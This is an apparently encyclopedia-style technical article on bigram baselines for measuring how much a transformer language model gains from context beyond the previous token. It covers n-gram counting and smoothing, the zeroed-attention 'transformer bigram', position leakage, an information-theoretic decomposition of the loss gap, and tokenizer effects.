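# Bigram baselines as a measure of how much a language model uses context beyond the previous token

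## Next-token prediction, cross-entropy and bigram models

A bigram baseline is a language model that predicts each token using only the token before it. Researchers test it on the same passages as an ordinary language model, which can use all of the preceding text. The difference between their scores measures how much the ordinary model gains from context beyond the previous token.

Bigram models are much older than the neural networks they are now used to measure. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested generating sentences from them in 1948. Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, described them and their close relatives as by far the most widely used language models. Speech recognisers used them to choose "he is too forbearing" over "he is two four baring", which sounds the same. Researchers started using them more recently as a baseline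 for the transformer, the network behind current language models. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained a transformer that could use only the last token while studying whether a model computes things early because later predictions will need them (pre-caching) or only reuses what it computed for the present prediction (breadcrumbs).

### Tokens and the next one

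The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a good model gives "blue" a fairly high probability and "refrigerator" a very low one.

In practice the units are tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. A common way to choose them is byte-pair encoding, which Mesham, Hayward and colleagues (2021) describe in *Low-Resource Language Modelling of South African Languages*. It starts from single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. With a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, their tokenizer splits the isiZulu phrase "Ubusuku obuhle" into "Ubu", "suku", "obu" and "hle". Frequent words tend to stay whole, while rare ones tend to be split.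 The worked examples below treat each word as one token, which doesn't affect the arithmetic.

A text is a sequence of tokens x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on. After reading x_1 to x_t, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of being x_(t+1). The model's probability for the whole text is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually occurred. This follows exactly from the chain rule of probability.

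The previous token is x_t, the last token the model has read when it predicts x_(t+1). Writers on bigram models call it "previous" because they count back from the word they want to predict. Writers on transformers usually count from the input, so Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, call x_t the current token and use "prior tokens" only for the tokens before it. A transformer that uses "only the current token" is therefore a bigram model.

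### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A good model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. To turn this into a score, take the probability the model gave to each actual next token, take the logarithm, reverse the sign, and average over the text:

H = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(x_(t+1) | x_1, …, x_t)

The sum runs over the N predictions in the text, and H is the model's cross-entropy on it. Training a language model mostly means adjusting its parameters to lower H, so papers also call it the loss. A model that gave probability 1 to every actual next token would score 0. H has no upper limit because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, and one badly misjudged token can raise H as much as dozens of easy ones lower it.

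Cross-entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, as above, and in bits when it is base 2. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443 bits. Chen uses bits. Neural network software normally uses nats, and a cross-entropy given without a unit is usually in nats.

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy H. It equals e^H if H is in nats or 2^H if H is in bits, and both give the same number. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a language of three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word probability 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text, or a cross-entropy of 1.10 nats. A second model gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. On the text "red red red red blue", its perplexity is 1.89, or 0.64 nats, although three words remain possible at every step. Perplexity is therefore the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain. Because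 perplexity is exponential in cross-entropy, reducing cross-entropy by one nat always divides perplexity by about 2.72.

The difference between two models' average scores per token is meaningful only if both models use the same tokens and are tested on text that was not in their training data. A tokenizer that cuts a text into fewer, longer pieces spreads the same total uncertainty over fewer predictions, so the average rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. Mesham and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the total number of bits by the number of characters instead of tokens. The test text must be new to the models because a model can score very well on passages it has memorized.

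### Estimating a bigram model by counting

An n-gram model predicts the next token from only the previous n−1 tokens, so a trigram model uses two and a bigram model uses one. In the Walden Pond example, a bigram model replaces the probability of "blue" after the whole phrase with its probability after "beautifully". This approximation is crude, but long phrases occur too rarely for counts to give reliable estimates of the next word. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences.

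For pairs, counting works tolerably well. The estimate is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the number of times its first member occurs:

p(x_(t+1) | x_t) = count(x_t x_(t+1)) / count(x_t)

Chen works through an example with a three-line corpus: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "she read a book by Cher". Each line has a start marker, so that the first word has a preceding token, and an end marker. The word "read" occurs three times and is followed by "a" twice, so the estimated probability of "a" after "read" is 2/3. The sentence "John read a book" isn't in the corpus, but every pair of adjacent tokens in it is. Its cross-entropy is computed from five predictions, one for each of the four words and one for the end marker.

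| Previous token | Next token | Probability from counts | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | John | 1/3 | 1.099 |
| John | read | 1/1 | 0.000 |
| read | a | 2/3 | 0.405 |
| a | book | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| book | end marker | 1/2 | 0.693 |

The last column adds up to 2.890. Dividing by five gives 0.578 nats per token, or 0.834 bits, which is a perplexity of 1.78. This is far lower than any model achieves on real English, because a three-line corpus allows so few continuations.

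Changing one word gives "Moby read a book". In the corpus, "Moby" occurs once and is followed by "Dick", so the pair "Moby read" has a count of zero. Its estimated probability is therefore zero, and −ln 0 is infinite. One such pair makes the cross-entropy infinite for a test text of any length. More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Jurafsky and Martin report that Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, of which 29,066 are different. That allows some 844 million possible pairs, and the works can contain at most about one in a thousand of them. They also give the pair counts for eight words from 9,332 sentences spoken or typed to a restaurant guide. Although they picked words that go together, such as "eat", "Chinese" and "food", half of the 64 possible pairs never occur.

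Smoothing is the general name for the cure: take some probability away from the pairs in the corpus and give it to those that are missing. The simplest method adds one to every count. With eleven different words in Chen's corpus, the estimate for "read" after "Moby" rises from 0/1 to 1/12, and "Moby read a book" gets a probability of about 0.00003. The price falls on the pairs that did occur. "John read a book" drops from a probability of about 0.06 to 0.0001, and its cross-entropy rises from 0.58 to 1.80 nats. (Chen leaves the end marker out of the eleven. With it, the figure would be 1.88.)

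Adding one is too generous to the missing pairs when the vocabulary is large. In the restaurant data, with 1,446 different words, it cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. A better method mixes the bigram estimate with the plain frequency of the next word:

p_mixed(x_(t+1) | x_t) = λ × p(x_(t+1) | x_t) + (1 − λ) × p(x_(t+1))

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Chen's example is a corpus in which neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs. Adding one treats the two pairs alike. The mixture favours "burnish the", as it should, because "the" is far commoner than "thou". For a baseline the choice of method is more than a technicality, since a badly smoothed bigram model predicts worse than one token of context would allow.

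Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and tested them on another 1.5 million. The unigram model, which uses only the frequency of each word, had a perplexity of 962. The bigram model had 170 and the trigram model 109. These correspond to cross-entropies of 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69 nats per word. The first word of context lowers cross-entropy by 1.73 nats, and the second lowers it by only another 0.44. The second reduction is smaller partly because the models are estimated from counts, and a table of triples has far more empty cells than a table of pairs.

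A model is a bigram model if its prediction depends on x_t and no other token, however it computes the probabilities from x_t. It can be a neural network instead of a table of counts. The first neural language models took a fixed number of preceding words as input, and Mesham and colleagues describe them as n-gram models in neural form.

### How earlier tokens reach a transformer's prediction

For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector of numbers called the hidden state. It starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence, and successive layers (a dozen in small models, 96 or more in large ones) then revise it. The model computes its probabilities for x_(t+1) from the final hidden state at position t.

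Each layer has an attention step, in which a position takes in material from other positions, and a feedforward step, in which a small network transforms each hidden state on its own. For the attention step the layer multiplies the hidden state at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three further vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query at position t serves to find relevant positions, the keys are what it searches among, and the values are the material it collects. In the account of Jurafsky and Martin, the computation at position t goes as follows:

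1. Take the dot product of q_t with the key k_s of every position s up to and including t, and divide it by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The result is a score for each position.
2. Exponentiate the scores and divide each by their sum, an operation with the name softmax. This gives weights a_(t,s) that are positive and add up to 1.
3. Add up the values in proportion to the weights, Σ a_(t,s) v_s, pass the total through one more matrix, and add the result to the hidden state at t.

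A layer runs several such computations side by side, each with its own matrices, and combines what they return.

Attention in a language model is causal, meaning that position t can attend to itself and earlier positions but not to later ones, which contain the token it must predict. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, enforces this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of exactly zero.

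Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. The feedforward step and the normalisation steps that keep the numbers in range handle each hidden state separately. Wu and colleagues describe a position's dependence on the past as "mediated purely by the attention mechanism". This dependence can be indirect. For example, by the fifth layer the hidden state at position 8 may already hold information from position 3, and position 12 can get it by attending to position 8 without attending to position 3.

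Jurafsky and Martin's example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" illustrates this division. When a model has to predict "are", the previous token, "cabinet", is of little help and, if anything, makes "is" more likely. The plural noun "keys" is three words before "cabinet". It can affect the prediction only if attention at "cabinet" draws on the position of "keys", or on a position in between that has already done so. After "Moby", by contrast, a model can give "Dick" a high probability whatever came earlier.

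Cross-entropy averages over both sorts of prediction, so a low loss shows that a model predicts well but not how much of its success came from the last token and how much from the text before it. The last token can account for most of it. In the newspaper figures, the single previous word accounts for 1.73 of the 2.18 nats that separate the trigram model from plain word frequencies. A transformer can use hundreds or thousands of earlier tokens, and measuring how much it gains from those before the previous one requires knowing how low the loss would have been with the previous token alone.

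## How a transformer is restricted to the previous token

A transformer uses earlier tokens only through attention, so it becomes a bigram model if attention supplies nothing from earlier positions. Wu and colleagues replace the keys and values of all earlier positions with zeros and leave the rest of the network unchanged. They call the result a "transformer bigram".

The full model in this experiment has the architecture of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Wu and colleagues trained both the full model and the transformer bigram from random starting values on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, with the passages cut to 64 tokens.

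The zeros are in place during both training and evaluation. Adding them only after training would give a poor baseline, because the model's parameters would already have adapted to attention outputs that draw on the whole text. Its loss would rise partly because it lacked information and partly because its layers were receiving inputs unlike any in its training. A model trained with the zeros can learn to predict as well as one token allows.

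### The attention formula

Wu and colleagues write i for the position that makes the prediction, so x_i is the previous token, and j for any position it can attend to. Ordinary attention at position i returns

y_i = Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j) v_j / Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j)

where both sums run over positions 1 to i. (The appendix to their paper leaves out the causal mask and the division of each score by √d. Here the sums stop at i to allow for the mask, and q · k stands for the score after the division.)

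Their modified version uses the true key and value for position i itself and substitutes, k̃_j and ṽ_j, for all the others:

y_i = [exp(q_i · k_i) v_i + Σ_(j<i) exp(q_i · k̃_j) ṽ_j] / [exp(q_i · k_i) + Σ_(j<i) exp(q_i · k̃_j)]

For a whole passage, let Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per position. The same computation in matrix form is

A = softmax(Q K̃ᵀ + diag(Q (K − K̃)ᵀ))

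Y = A Ṽ + diag(A) (V − Ṽ)

Here softmax acts on each row separately, and diag keeps the diagonal of a matrix and sets everything else to zero. The diagonal holds each position's attention to itself, which is why Wu and colleagues call the keys and values they replace "off-diagonal". The diag term in the first line restores each position's true score for itself, and the one in the second line restores its true value. (A token-by-token version in the appendix has a minus sign where the second line has a plus. The plus is correct, since a minus would give a position's own value the wrong sign.)

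Wu and colleagues use this formula for several models and change only the substitutes. For myopic training, the substitutes have the same numerical values as the true keys and values but pass no gradient back to earlier positions. For the transformer bigram, every k̃_j and ṽ_j is zero. The second line then reduces to Y = diag(A) V, or, for a single position,

y_i = a_ii v_i

where a_ii is the weight that position i gives to itself. Attention now returns a scaled copy of the position's own value and nothing else.

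This excludes earlier tokens no matter how many layers the network has. Before the first layer, the hidden state at position i depends only on x_i and i. The first layer computes v_i and a_ii from that hidden state and i, and its feedforward step works on each position separately. The hidden state after the first layer therefore depends only on x_i and i, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

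Both the keys and the values have to be zero. If only the values were zero, the earlier keys would still enter the denominator, so the size of y_i would depend on the earlier tokens. If only the keys were zero, every earlier position would receive the same weight, and y_i would include the sum of all the earlier values, which would be a rough record of which tokens had occurred.

### Position leakage

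A zero key does not produce a zero weight. The dot product of q_i with a zero vector is 0, and exp(0) is 1, so each earlier position still adds 1 to the softmax denominator. Position i has i − 1 earlier positions. If s is its attention score for itself, its weight on itself is

a_ii = e^s / (e^s + i − 1)

With s = 5, e^s is about 148.4. At position 64, the end of a passage in this experiment, the weight is 148.4 / (148.4 + 63), or about 0.70. The other 0.30 falls on zero values and contributes nothing. The same token with the same score would have a weight of 1 at the start of the passage, so its attention output shrinks by about 30% by position 64.

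| Score s | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 10 | Position 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Other researchers have deliberately added a constant to the denominator. In 2023, Miller proposed adding 1, so that an attention step can return almost nothing when no position is relevant. *ReLIC* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, points out that this is equivalent to adding a token with k = 0 and v = 0. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes the effect as a uniform reduction in output size. The transformer bigram has i − 1 such tokens at position i instead of one, so the possible reduction grows with i.

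Later layers can detect this shrinkage because each layer adds its attention output to the hidden state. A smaller output changes the direction of the sum as well as its length, and normalisation doesn't remove the change in direction. Training can lead the model to use this signal or to suppress it by raising s, since at s = 10 the weight at position 64 is still 0.997.

The position information that leaks through the softmax denominator is nothing new to GPT-2, which already adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector before the first layer. The leak would matter more in the many recent models that use rotary position embeddings, which affect attention only through the distance between two positions. That distance is always zero when a position attends to itself, so in a transformer bigram built from such a model, the softmax denominator would be the only source of information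 about position.

The baseline can therefore learn p(x_(t+1) | x_t, t), the probability of the next token given the last token and its position, whereas a strict bigram model uses only the last token. Position can help with prediction. For example, a full stop at position 2 of a passage is more likely to belong to a numbered list or an abbreviation than one at position 40, so different tokens tend to follow it. The advantage is probably small for most tokens, and it doesn't favour either side of the comparison because the full model has the same information about position.

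Leakage through the denominator is inferred from the published formula, but Wu and colleagues do not report it. The leakage would not occur in an implementation that excluded earlier positions from the softmax.

### Masking and the zero-layer transformer

Causal attention sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, and doing the same for earlier positions excludes them too. Position i's attention weight on itself is then exactly 1, so its attention output y_i equals its own value vector v_i. The result is the same as running the model on each token alone, with the position vector it would have had in the passage. Giving every token the same position vector as well would produce a strict bigram model.

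Masking is the cleaner construction if the only goal is a bigram baseline. Wu and colleagues probably set keys and values to zero instead because myopic training already required code for substituting them. The choice should make little practical difference in GPT-2, since the model receives position information either way.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a simpler model that has no layers at all. A matrix W_E turns the last token into a vector, and a matrix W_U turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The whole model is the product

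T = W_U W_E

and a softmax converts its scores into probabilities. The best such a model can do, as Elhage and colleagues note, is approximate the bigram log-probabilities.

The match is only approximate because the vector between the two matrices is much shorter than the vocabulary. At GPT-2's sizes, T is a 50,257 by 50,257 table of scores, but its rank is at most 768, so every token's list of scores is a combination of the same 768 patterns. The transformer bigram has the same limit because it also computes its scores from a final vector of 768 numbers.

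If W_E and W_U are separate matrices and position is ignored, a zero-layer model can represent every set of predictions that the twelve-layer transformer bigram can, since W_E can directly store the final vector that the layers would have computed for each token. Training the two models may still lead to different predictions.

The layers make a difference when the same matrix is used to embed the input tokens and to score the output tokens, as in GPT-2. With zero layers, such a model's score for "Obama" after "Barack" is the dot product of the two tokens' vectors. "Barack" after "Obama" gets the same score, although one order is much more common than the other. Layers between the input and the output remove this symmetry.

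### Trained and counted baselines

A table of pair counts is too large for the training set to fill. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, pairs. The training set has 4.6 million passages of at most 64 tokens, or at most 294 million tokens in total. Even if no pair occurred twice, at least 88% of the table's cells would be empty, and the real share must be higher because pairs do repeat.

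The data contain an average of 5,900 tokens for each row of the table. Rows for common tokens have far more, so sparse data is mainly a problem for rare tokens, which may have only a handful of recorded continuations. A counted model relies on smoothing to fill in the rest. A trained model can instead give similar vectors to tokens that behave alike, so what it has learned about the continuations of a common token also improves its predictions after a similar rare one.

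Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, tested when this sharing helps. They generated random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 training strings from each, and compared several methods of recovering the original probabilities. Some of the models had an arbitrary set of probabilities for every context, while others computed the probabilities from shared parameters, so that similar contexts had similar continuations. They scored each method by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better), which is how much higher the recovered model's −log p is than the true model's, on average over whole strings.

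| Random model | Smoothed counts | Neural n-gram model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 6, 16 symbols, arbitrary probabilities | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| n = 4, 256 symbols, shared parameters | 5.0 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| n = 8, 256 symbols, shared parameters | 67.6 | 9.1 | 16.9 |

Counting was clearly the best method when the probabilities were arbitrary, because the contexts had no parameters in common. With shared parameters and long contexts, it did much worse than either network, because most contexts appeared too rarely for counts to give good estimates. At n = 4, smoothed counts were still slightly better than the transformer.

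The neural n-gram model is more similar to the transformer bigram than the study's transformers are, because it receives only a fixed number of preceding symbols. The transformers received the whole string and had to learn that only the last few symbols mattered. The neural n-gram model was the best method in the main comparisons with shared parameters, which run from n = 4 to n = 12. In real text, most nouns have similar continuations, but nothing about other names predicts that "Dick" follows "Moby", so only some of the structure is shared. Svete and colleagues also used vocabularies of at most 256 symbols, and at most 16 in their bigram models. Their results make it plausible that a trained baseline beats a counted one on GPT-2's vocabulary, but they don't establish it.

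A counted model remains useful as a check on a trained one because it has no learning rate to set and no training run that could end too early. If a smoothed table of counts from the same passages had a lower cross-entropy than the transformer bigram on the same test text, the transformer bigram would not be predicting as well as the previous token allows. Using its score as the baseline would then exaggerate how much the full model gains from context beyond the previous token.

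### What the matched architecture controls for

The main reason to train a transformer bigram instead of counting pairs is that almost everything else can stay the same. Wu and colleagues trained both models with the same tokenizer, training set and optimiser, using a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and batches of 512 passages for about 9,000 steps. The two models also have the same number of parameters, so none of these factors can explain a difference in their losses.

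Each model trained on the data only once. One of the paper's authors explains in *Distillation of 'Do language models plan for future tokens'* (2024), a summary that Wu reviewed in draft, that this was to avoid overfitting and other effects of small datasets. The same author calls using an equal number of steps "the fairest we could come up with" for comparing the full and myopic models, and argues that any unfairness would disadvantage the myopic model and so only make pre-caching look more important than it is.

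That argument doesn't apply to the bigram baseline, where too little training would make the gain from context look too large. A shared learning rate may also suit one model better than the other. To get the lowest possible bigram loss, a researcher would tune the baseline separately and train it until its loss stopped falling.

The transformer bigram has as many parameters as the full model but can make less use of them. GPT-2 small has about 14 million query and key parameters (two 768 by 768 matrices in each of 12 layers), or 11% of the total. In the full model, they determine which earlier positions contribute to a prediction. In the transformer bigram, they affect only the score s, and so only the size of y_i. With masking, they would have no effect. The value matrices and the matrices applied to the attention outputs still have some effect in the transformer bigram, but they do little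 more than transform the position's own hidden state again.

This idle capacity is unlikely to hurt the baseline much. With 50,257 tokens and 64 positions, the baseline can receive only about 3.2 million different inputs, and a strict bigram model can receive only 50,257. The full model has to handle a practically unlimited variety of texts with the same number of parameters. If the baseline falls well short of the best possible bigram predictions, the more likely causes are its training and the shortage of data on rare tokens.

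### Checking the restriction

Position 1 provides a simple check because it has no earlier keys or values to replace. Its weight on itself is 1 in both models, so both formulas give y_1 = v_1. With identical parameters, the two models would make the same prediction of x_2. Even with different parameters, both predict x_2 from only x_1 and its position, so the lowest loss they could reach there is the same.

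After separate training, the full model and the baseline should have similar losses at position 1, but the losses need not be equal. The full model's parameters are shared across all 64 positions, including those with a long context, while the baseline's are used only to predict from one token. Wu and colleagues similarly found that their myopic model was slightly better than the full model at the start of a sequence, which they attribute to the myopic model using all its computation for the next token. A slightly better baseline at position 1 would therefore be no cause for concern. A much worse one would point to a fault in its training, because neither model has any earlier context at that position.

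A more direct test is to keep the last token and its position fixed and replace all the earlier tokens. The transformer bigram's predictions should stay the same apart from rounding error, and any larger change means that earlier tokens still affect them. Moving a token from position 2 to position 60 tests whether the baseline uses position. The size of any change in its predictions shows how far it departs from a strict bigram model for that token.

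## What the difference in loss measures and what changes its size

The bigram gap is the baseline's cross-entropy minus the full model's on the same text. If both models made the best possible predictions from the tokens they receive, the gap would equal the information that earlier tokens add about the next token beyond what the previous token provides. Real models make errors, so the gap also includes any difference between the two models' errors.

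### The decomposition

Suppose that a text comes from a source with fixed true probabilities p, and call the tokens before x_t the earlier text. A bigram model can do no better than predict with p(x_(t+1) | x_t). Its cross-entropy is then the conditional entropy H(next | last), the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who knows the last one. A real baseline predicts with somewhat different probabilities q_B, so its cross-entropy is higher:

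L_B = H(next | last) + D_B

D_B is the average of ln [p(x_(t+1) | x_t) / q_B(x_(t+1) | x_t)]. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the baseline from the true bigram distribution, and it is never negative. The full model has an excess loss D_F of the same kind, relative to the best predictions from the whole context:

L_F = H(next | last, earlier) + D_F

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

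L_B − L_F = I(next; earlier | last) + D_B − D_F

where I(next; earlier | last) stands for H(next | last) − H(next | last, earlier). This is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the earlier text, given the last token. It can't be negative, because extra context never raises the lowest achievable loss. Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026), in *Effective Context in Transformers*, use the same fact in their analysis of models with limited context.

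The length of the earlier text determines the position of the next token. Any benefit from knowing that position therefore counts towards the gap with a strict bigram baseline, but not with the transformer bigram.

The gap overstates the information in the earlier text if D_B is larger than D_F, and understates it if D_F is larger. Neither error can be calculated directly because nobody knows the true entropy of real text, but a better model with the same context gives a minimum for the error. If a smoothed table of counts has a loss 0.1 nats lower than the transformer bigram on a large test text, D_B is at least 0.1 nats.

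The same reasoning suggests that D_F is often substantial. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Cross-entropy on held-out text is about 0.43 nats per token lower for the model with 349 million parameters than for the one with 47 million. If the two models had equally long contexts, the smaller one's excess loss is at least that large. A bigram model has a much easier task, because it only has to estimate how the next token depends on the previous one.

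With a well-trained baseline, D_B is close to zero and the gap is a lower bound on the information in the earlier text. A larger full model usually increases the gap, although the text still contains the same information.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) defines information relative to the models an observer can use. Let V be the set of permitted models. The V-entropy H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected −ln probability that any model in V can reach when predicting Y from X. The V-information from X to Y is the V-entropy of Y without X minus H_V(Y | X). If V contains every possible function, these definitions reduce to Shannon's entropy and mutual information.

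Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. But for a reader with limited computation, it has almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates usable information. Ordinary text has milder cases. The tokens in "3,847 × 2,916 =" determine the answer, but a model that can't multiply gains little from them beyond the answer's approximate size.

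The bigram gap needs a conditional version, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, provide:

I_V(earlier → next | last) = H_V(next | last) − H_V(next | last, earlier)

Researchers have studied what the internal vectors of language models add to the identity of a word by training two small classifiers. They trained one on the word's vector together with the internal vector, and the other on the word's vector with zeros in place of the internal one. The transformer bigram uses the same principle.

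In the conditional method, both classifiers receive the word's own vector, just as both language models receive the last token. An older method compared a classifier that had only the internal vector with one that had only the word, which lowers the internal vector's score if it lacks information the word already provides. For part-of-speech tags and the top layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the older method gives 0.16 bits and the conditional method gives 0.20. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the conditional quantity to compare networks' internal representations.

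If V is the set of transformers with the GPT-2 small architecture, D_B and D_F shrink to the amounts by which each trained model falls short of the best model in V. Failing to compute something that no transformer of that size can compute then no longer counts as an error. But the result describes the text and the architecture together, so a difference between the gaps of two architectures isn't a fact about the text.

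V-information is never negative if V allows a model to ignore its input, a condition Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. A transformer roughly satisfies this condition because, if all its value matrices are zero, attention contributes nothing and the feedforward steps predict from the last token alone. A clearly negative bigram gap on a large test text would therefore suggest a problem with the full model's training or test text unlike the training data.

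### A binary example

If each symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones equals the one two steps back with probability 0.9, the odd and even positions form two separate chains, so the last symbol carries no information about the next. The best bigram model gives each symbol a probability of 0.5 and has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The best model with the full context has a cross-entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats, so the gap is 0.368 nats.

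If each symbol instead equals the previous one with probability 0.9, both models reach a loss of 0.325 and the gap is zero. The source is as predictable as before, but earlier text doesn't help predict the next symbol once the previous one is known.

The table also includes faulty models. They give a probability of 0.7 where the correct value is 0.9, except for the faulty baseline for the first source, which gives 0.7 to a repeat of the last symbol, where the correct value is 0.5.

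| Each symbol tends to repeat | Baseline | Full model | Baseline's loss | Full model's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the one two steps back | exact | exact | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| the one two steps back | exact | faulty | 0.693 | 0.441 | 0.252 |
| the one two steps back | faulty | exact | 0.780 | 0.325 | 0.455 |
| the one two steps back | faulty | faulty | 0.780 | 0.441 | 0.339 |
| the last one | exact | exact | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
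| the last one | faulty | exact | 0.441 | 0.325 | 0.116 |
| the last one | exact | faulty | 0.325 | 0.441 | −0.116 |

A faulty baseline produces a gap of 0.116 nats for the second source, even though that source's earlier text does not help predict the next token. When both models are faulty, their errors partly cancel, and the measured gap of 0.339 nats is closer to the true gap of 0.368 than when only one model is faulty.

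Trained transformers can make much larger errors on sources like these. Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024), in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, used a source in which each symbol differs from the one two steps back with probability 0.8. Using the earlier text can lower the loss on this source by 0.193 nats per symbol. Without a tokenizer, their transformers never did better than predicting from symbol frequencies, whatever the number of layers, attention heads or dimensions. The bigram gap of such a model would be about zero, and a researcher who didn't know the source could wrongly conclude that earlier symbols don't matter.

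The gap also doesn't show how far back the useful context is. A trigram model would close the 0.368 gap completely, because it receives the symbol two steps back. A source that instead repeats the symbol 50 steps back would have the same gap in a long text, but no trigram model could reduce it. Longer n-grams are needed to locate the useful context.

The gap also does not show how much each token contributes to the prediction. Suppose each symbol in a binary sequence has a 0.9 probability of being 1 if the two symbols before it differ, and a 0.9 probability of being 0 if they match. Knowing only one of those two symbols leaves the loss at 0.693 nats, while knowing both lowers it to 0.325. The full 0.368-nat gap is attributed to the earlier text, although the previous symbol is just as necessary.

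### Tokenizers

Suppose each pair of symbols becomes one token in the source that repeats the symbol two steps back. Each symbol in a token then depends on the symbol in the same position in the previous token. A bigram model on these tokens reaches 0.650 nats per token, or 0.325 per symbol, which is the lowest loss any model can reach. The gap falls from 0.368 to zero even though the text is unchanged, because the previous token now contains the symbols needed for prediction.

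Rajaraman and colleagues analyse the general effect with a tokenizer that turns every block of r symbols into a token. They consider sources in which each symbol depends on the one before it, and models that use only token frequencies. Such a model captures all the dependence within a token and misses only that between the last symbol of one token and the first of the next. For the source that repeats its last symbol, the excess loss is 0.368/r per symbol, or 0.046 for blocks of eight.

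A learned tokenizer had a similar effect on the transformers that had failed on the two-step source. With byte-pair encoding and only ten tokens, models with as few as one-seventieth of the parameters came close to the best possible loss. A model with a 20-token vocabulary predicted nearly the same distribution at almost every position, which a bigram baseline could also do. The gap in loss would again be near zero, this time because the tokens contain most of the useful context.

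Rajaraman and colleagues compared a character-level bigram model with token-frequency models, which use no context, for five common tokenizers on five datasets of real text. The token-frequency models had losses of 1.45 to 1.84 nats per character, and the character bigram had losses of 2.38 to 2.49. The token-frequency models had lower losses because their tokens were several characters long. The losses were measured on the same text used to estimate the frequencies, which favours models with large vocabularies, especially on the smallest dataset, but the difference is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

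The isiZulu experiments of Mesham and colleagues are consistent with this. Their counted n-gram models did best with a vocabulary of 500 tokens and five tokens of context. Their feedforward networks predicted slightly better, and did best with vocabularies of 8,000 or 10,000 tokens and only one token of context. Longer tokens may explain part of this, but the networks' ability to share what they learn between similar tokens may also contribute. Mesham and colleagues could not fully explain why more context didn't help the networks.

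Scores per token also need a common unit. For a gap, the conversion is

gap in bits per byte = gap in nats per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

The largest model in *Wieszcz-XIX* has a cross-entropy of 2.6726 nats per token, and its tokens average 3.356 bytes, which gives 1.149 bits per byte. On the same corpus, tokens average 3.079 bytes with a vocabulary of 4,000 and 4.208 bytes with a vocabulary of 32,000. The same 1.149 bits per byte would be 2.45 nats per token with the smaller vocabulary and 3.35 with the larger.

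Two studies of token frequencies show why the unit matters. In *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026), entropy per token rises steadily as byte-pair encoding merges more pairs. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), which uses 46 billion bytes of educational web text, a frequency model's total uncertainty about the text falls as the vocabulary grows, from the equivalent of 0.234 of the text's size with a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens to 0.221 with 196,000. The drop is only about 5% for a vocabulary eight times as large, so differences between modern vocabularies probably matter much less to a baseline than the difference between characters and tokens.

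Converting to bits per byte corrects the unit, but it doesn't change how much context each tokenizer packs into the previous token. Gaps from different tokenizers therefore measure slightly different things, even in the same unit. In the example with pairs, the gap is 0.368 nats per symbol with one tokenizer and zero with the other.

The amount of text in the last token also varies within a single tokenizer, from one character to a long word. Fesharaki and colleagues prove that the guaranteed benefit of tokenization depends on how often a window contains unusually little text, so average token length isn't enough to determine it. On encyclopedia text, they found that windows of 128 tokens almost always covered at least three to five times that many characters. Short and long tokens average out over a window that size, but a bigram baseline uses only one token, and when that token is a comma,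 it has to predict the next token from a single character.

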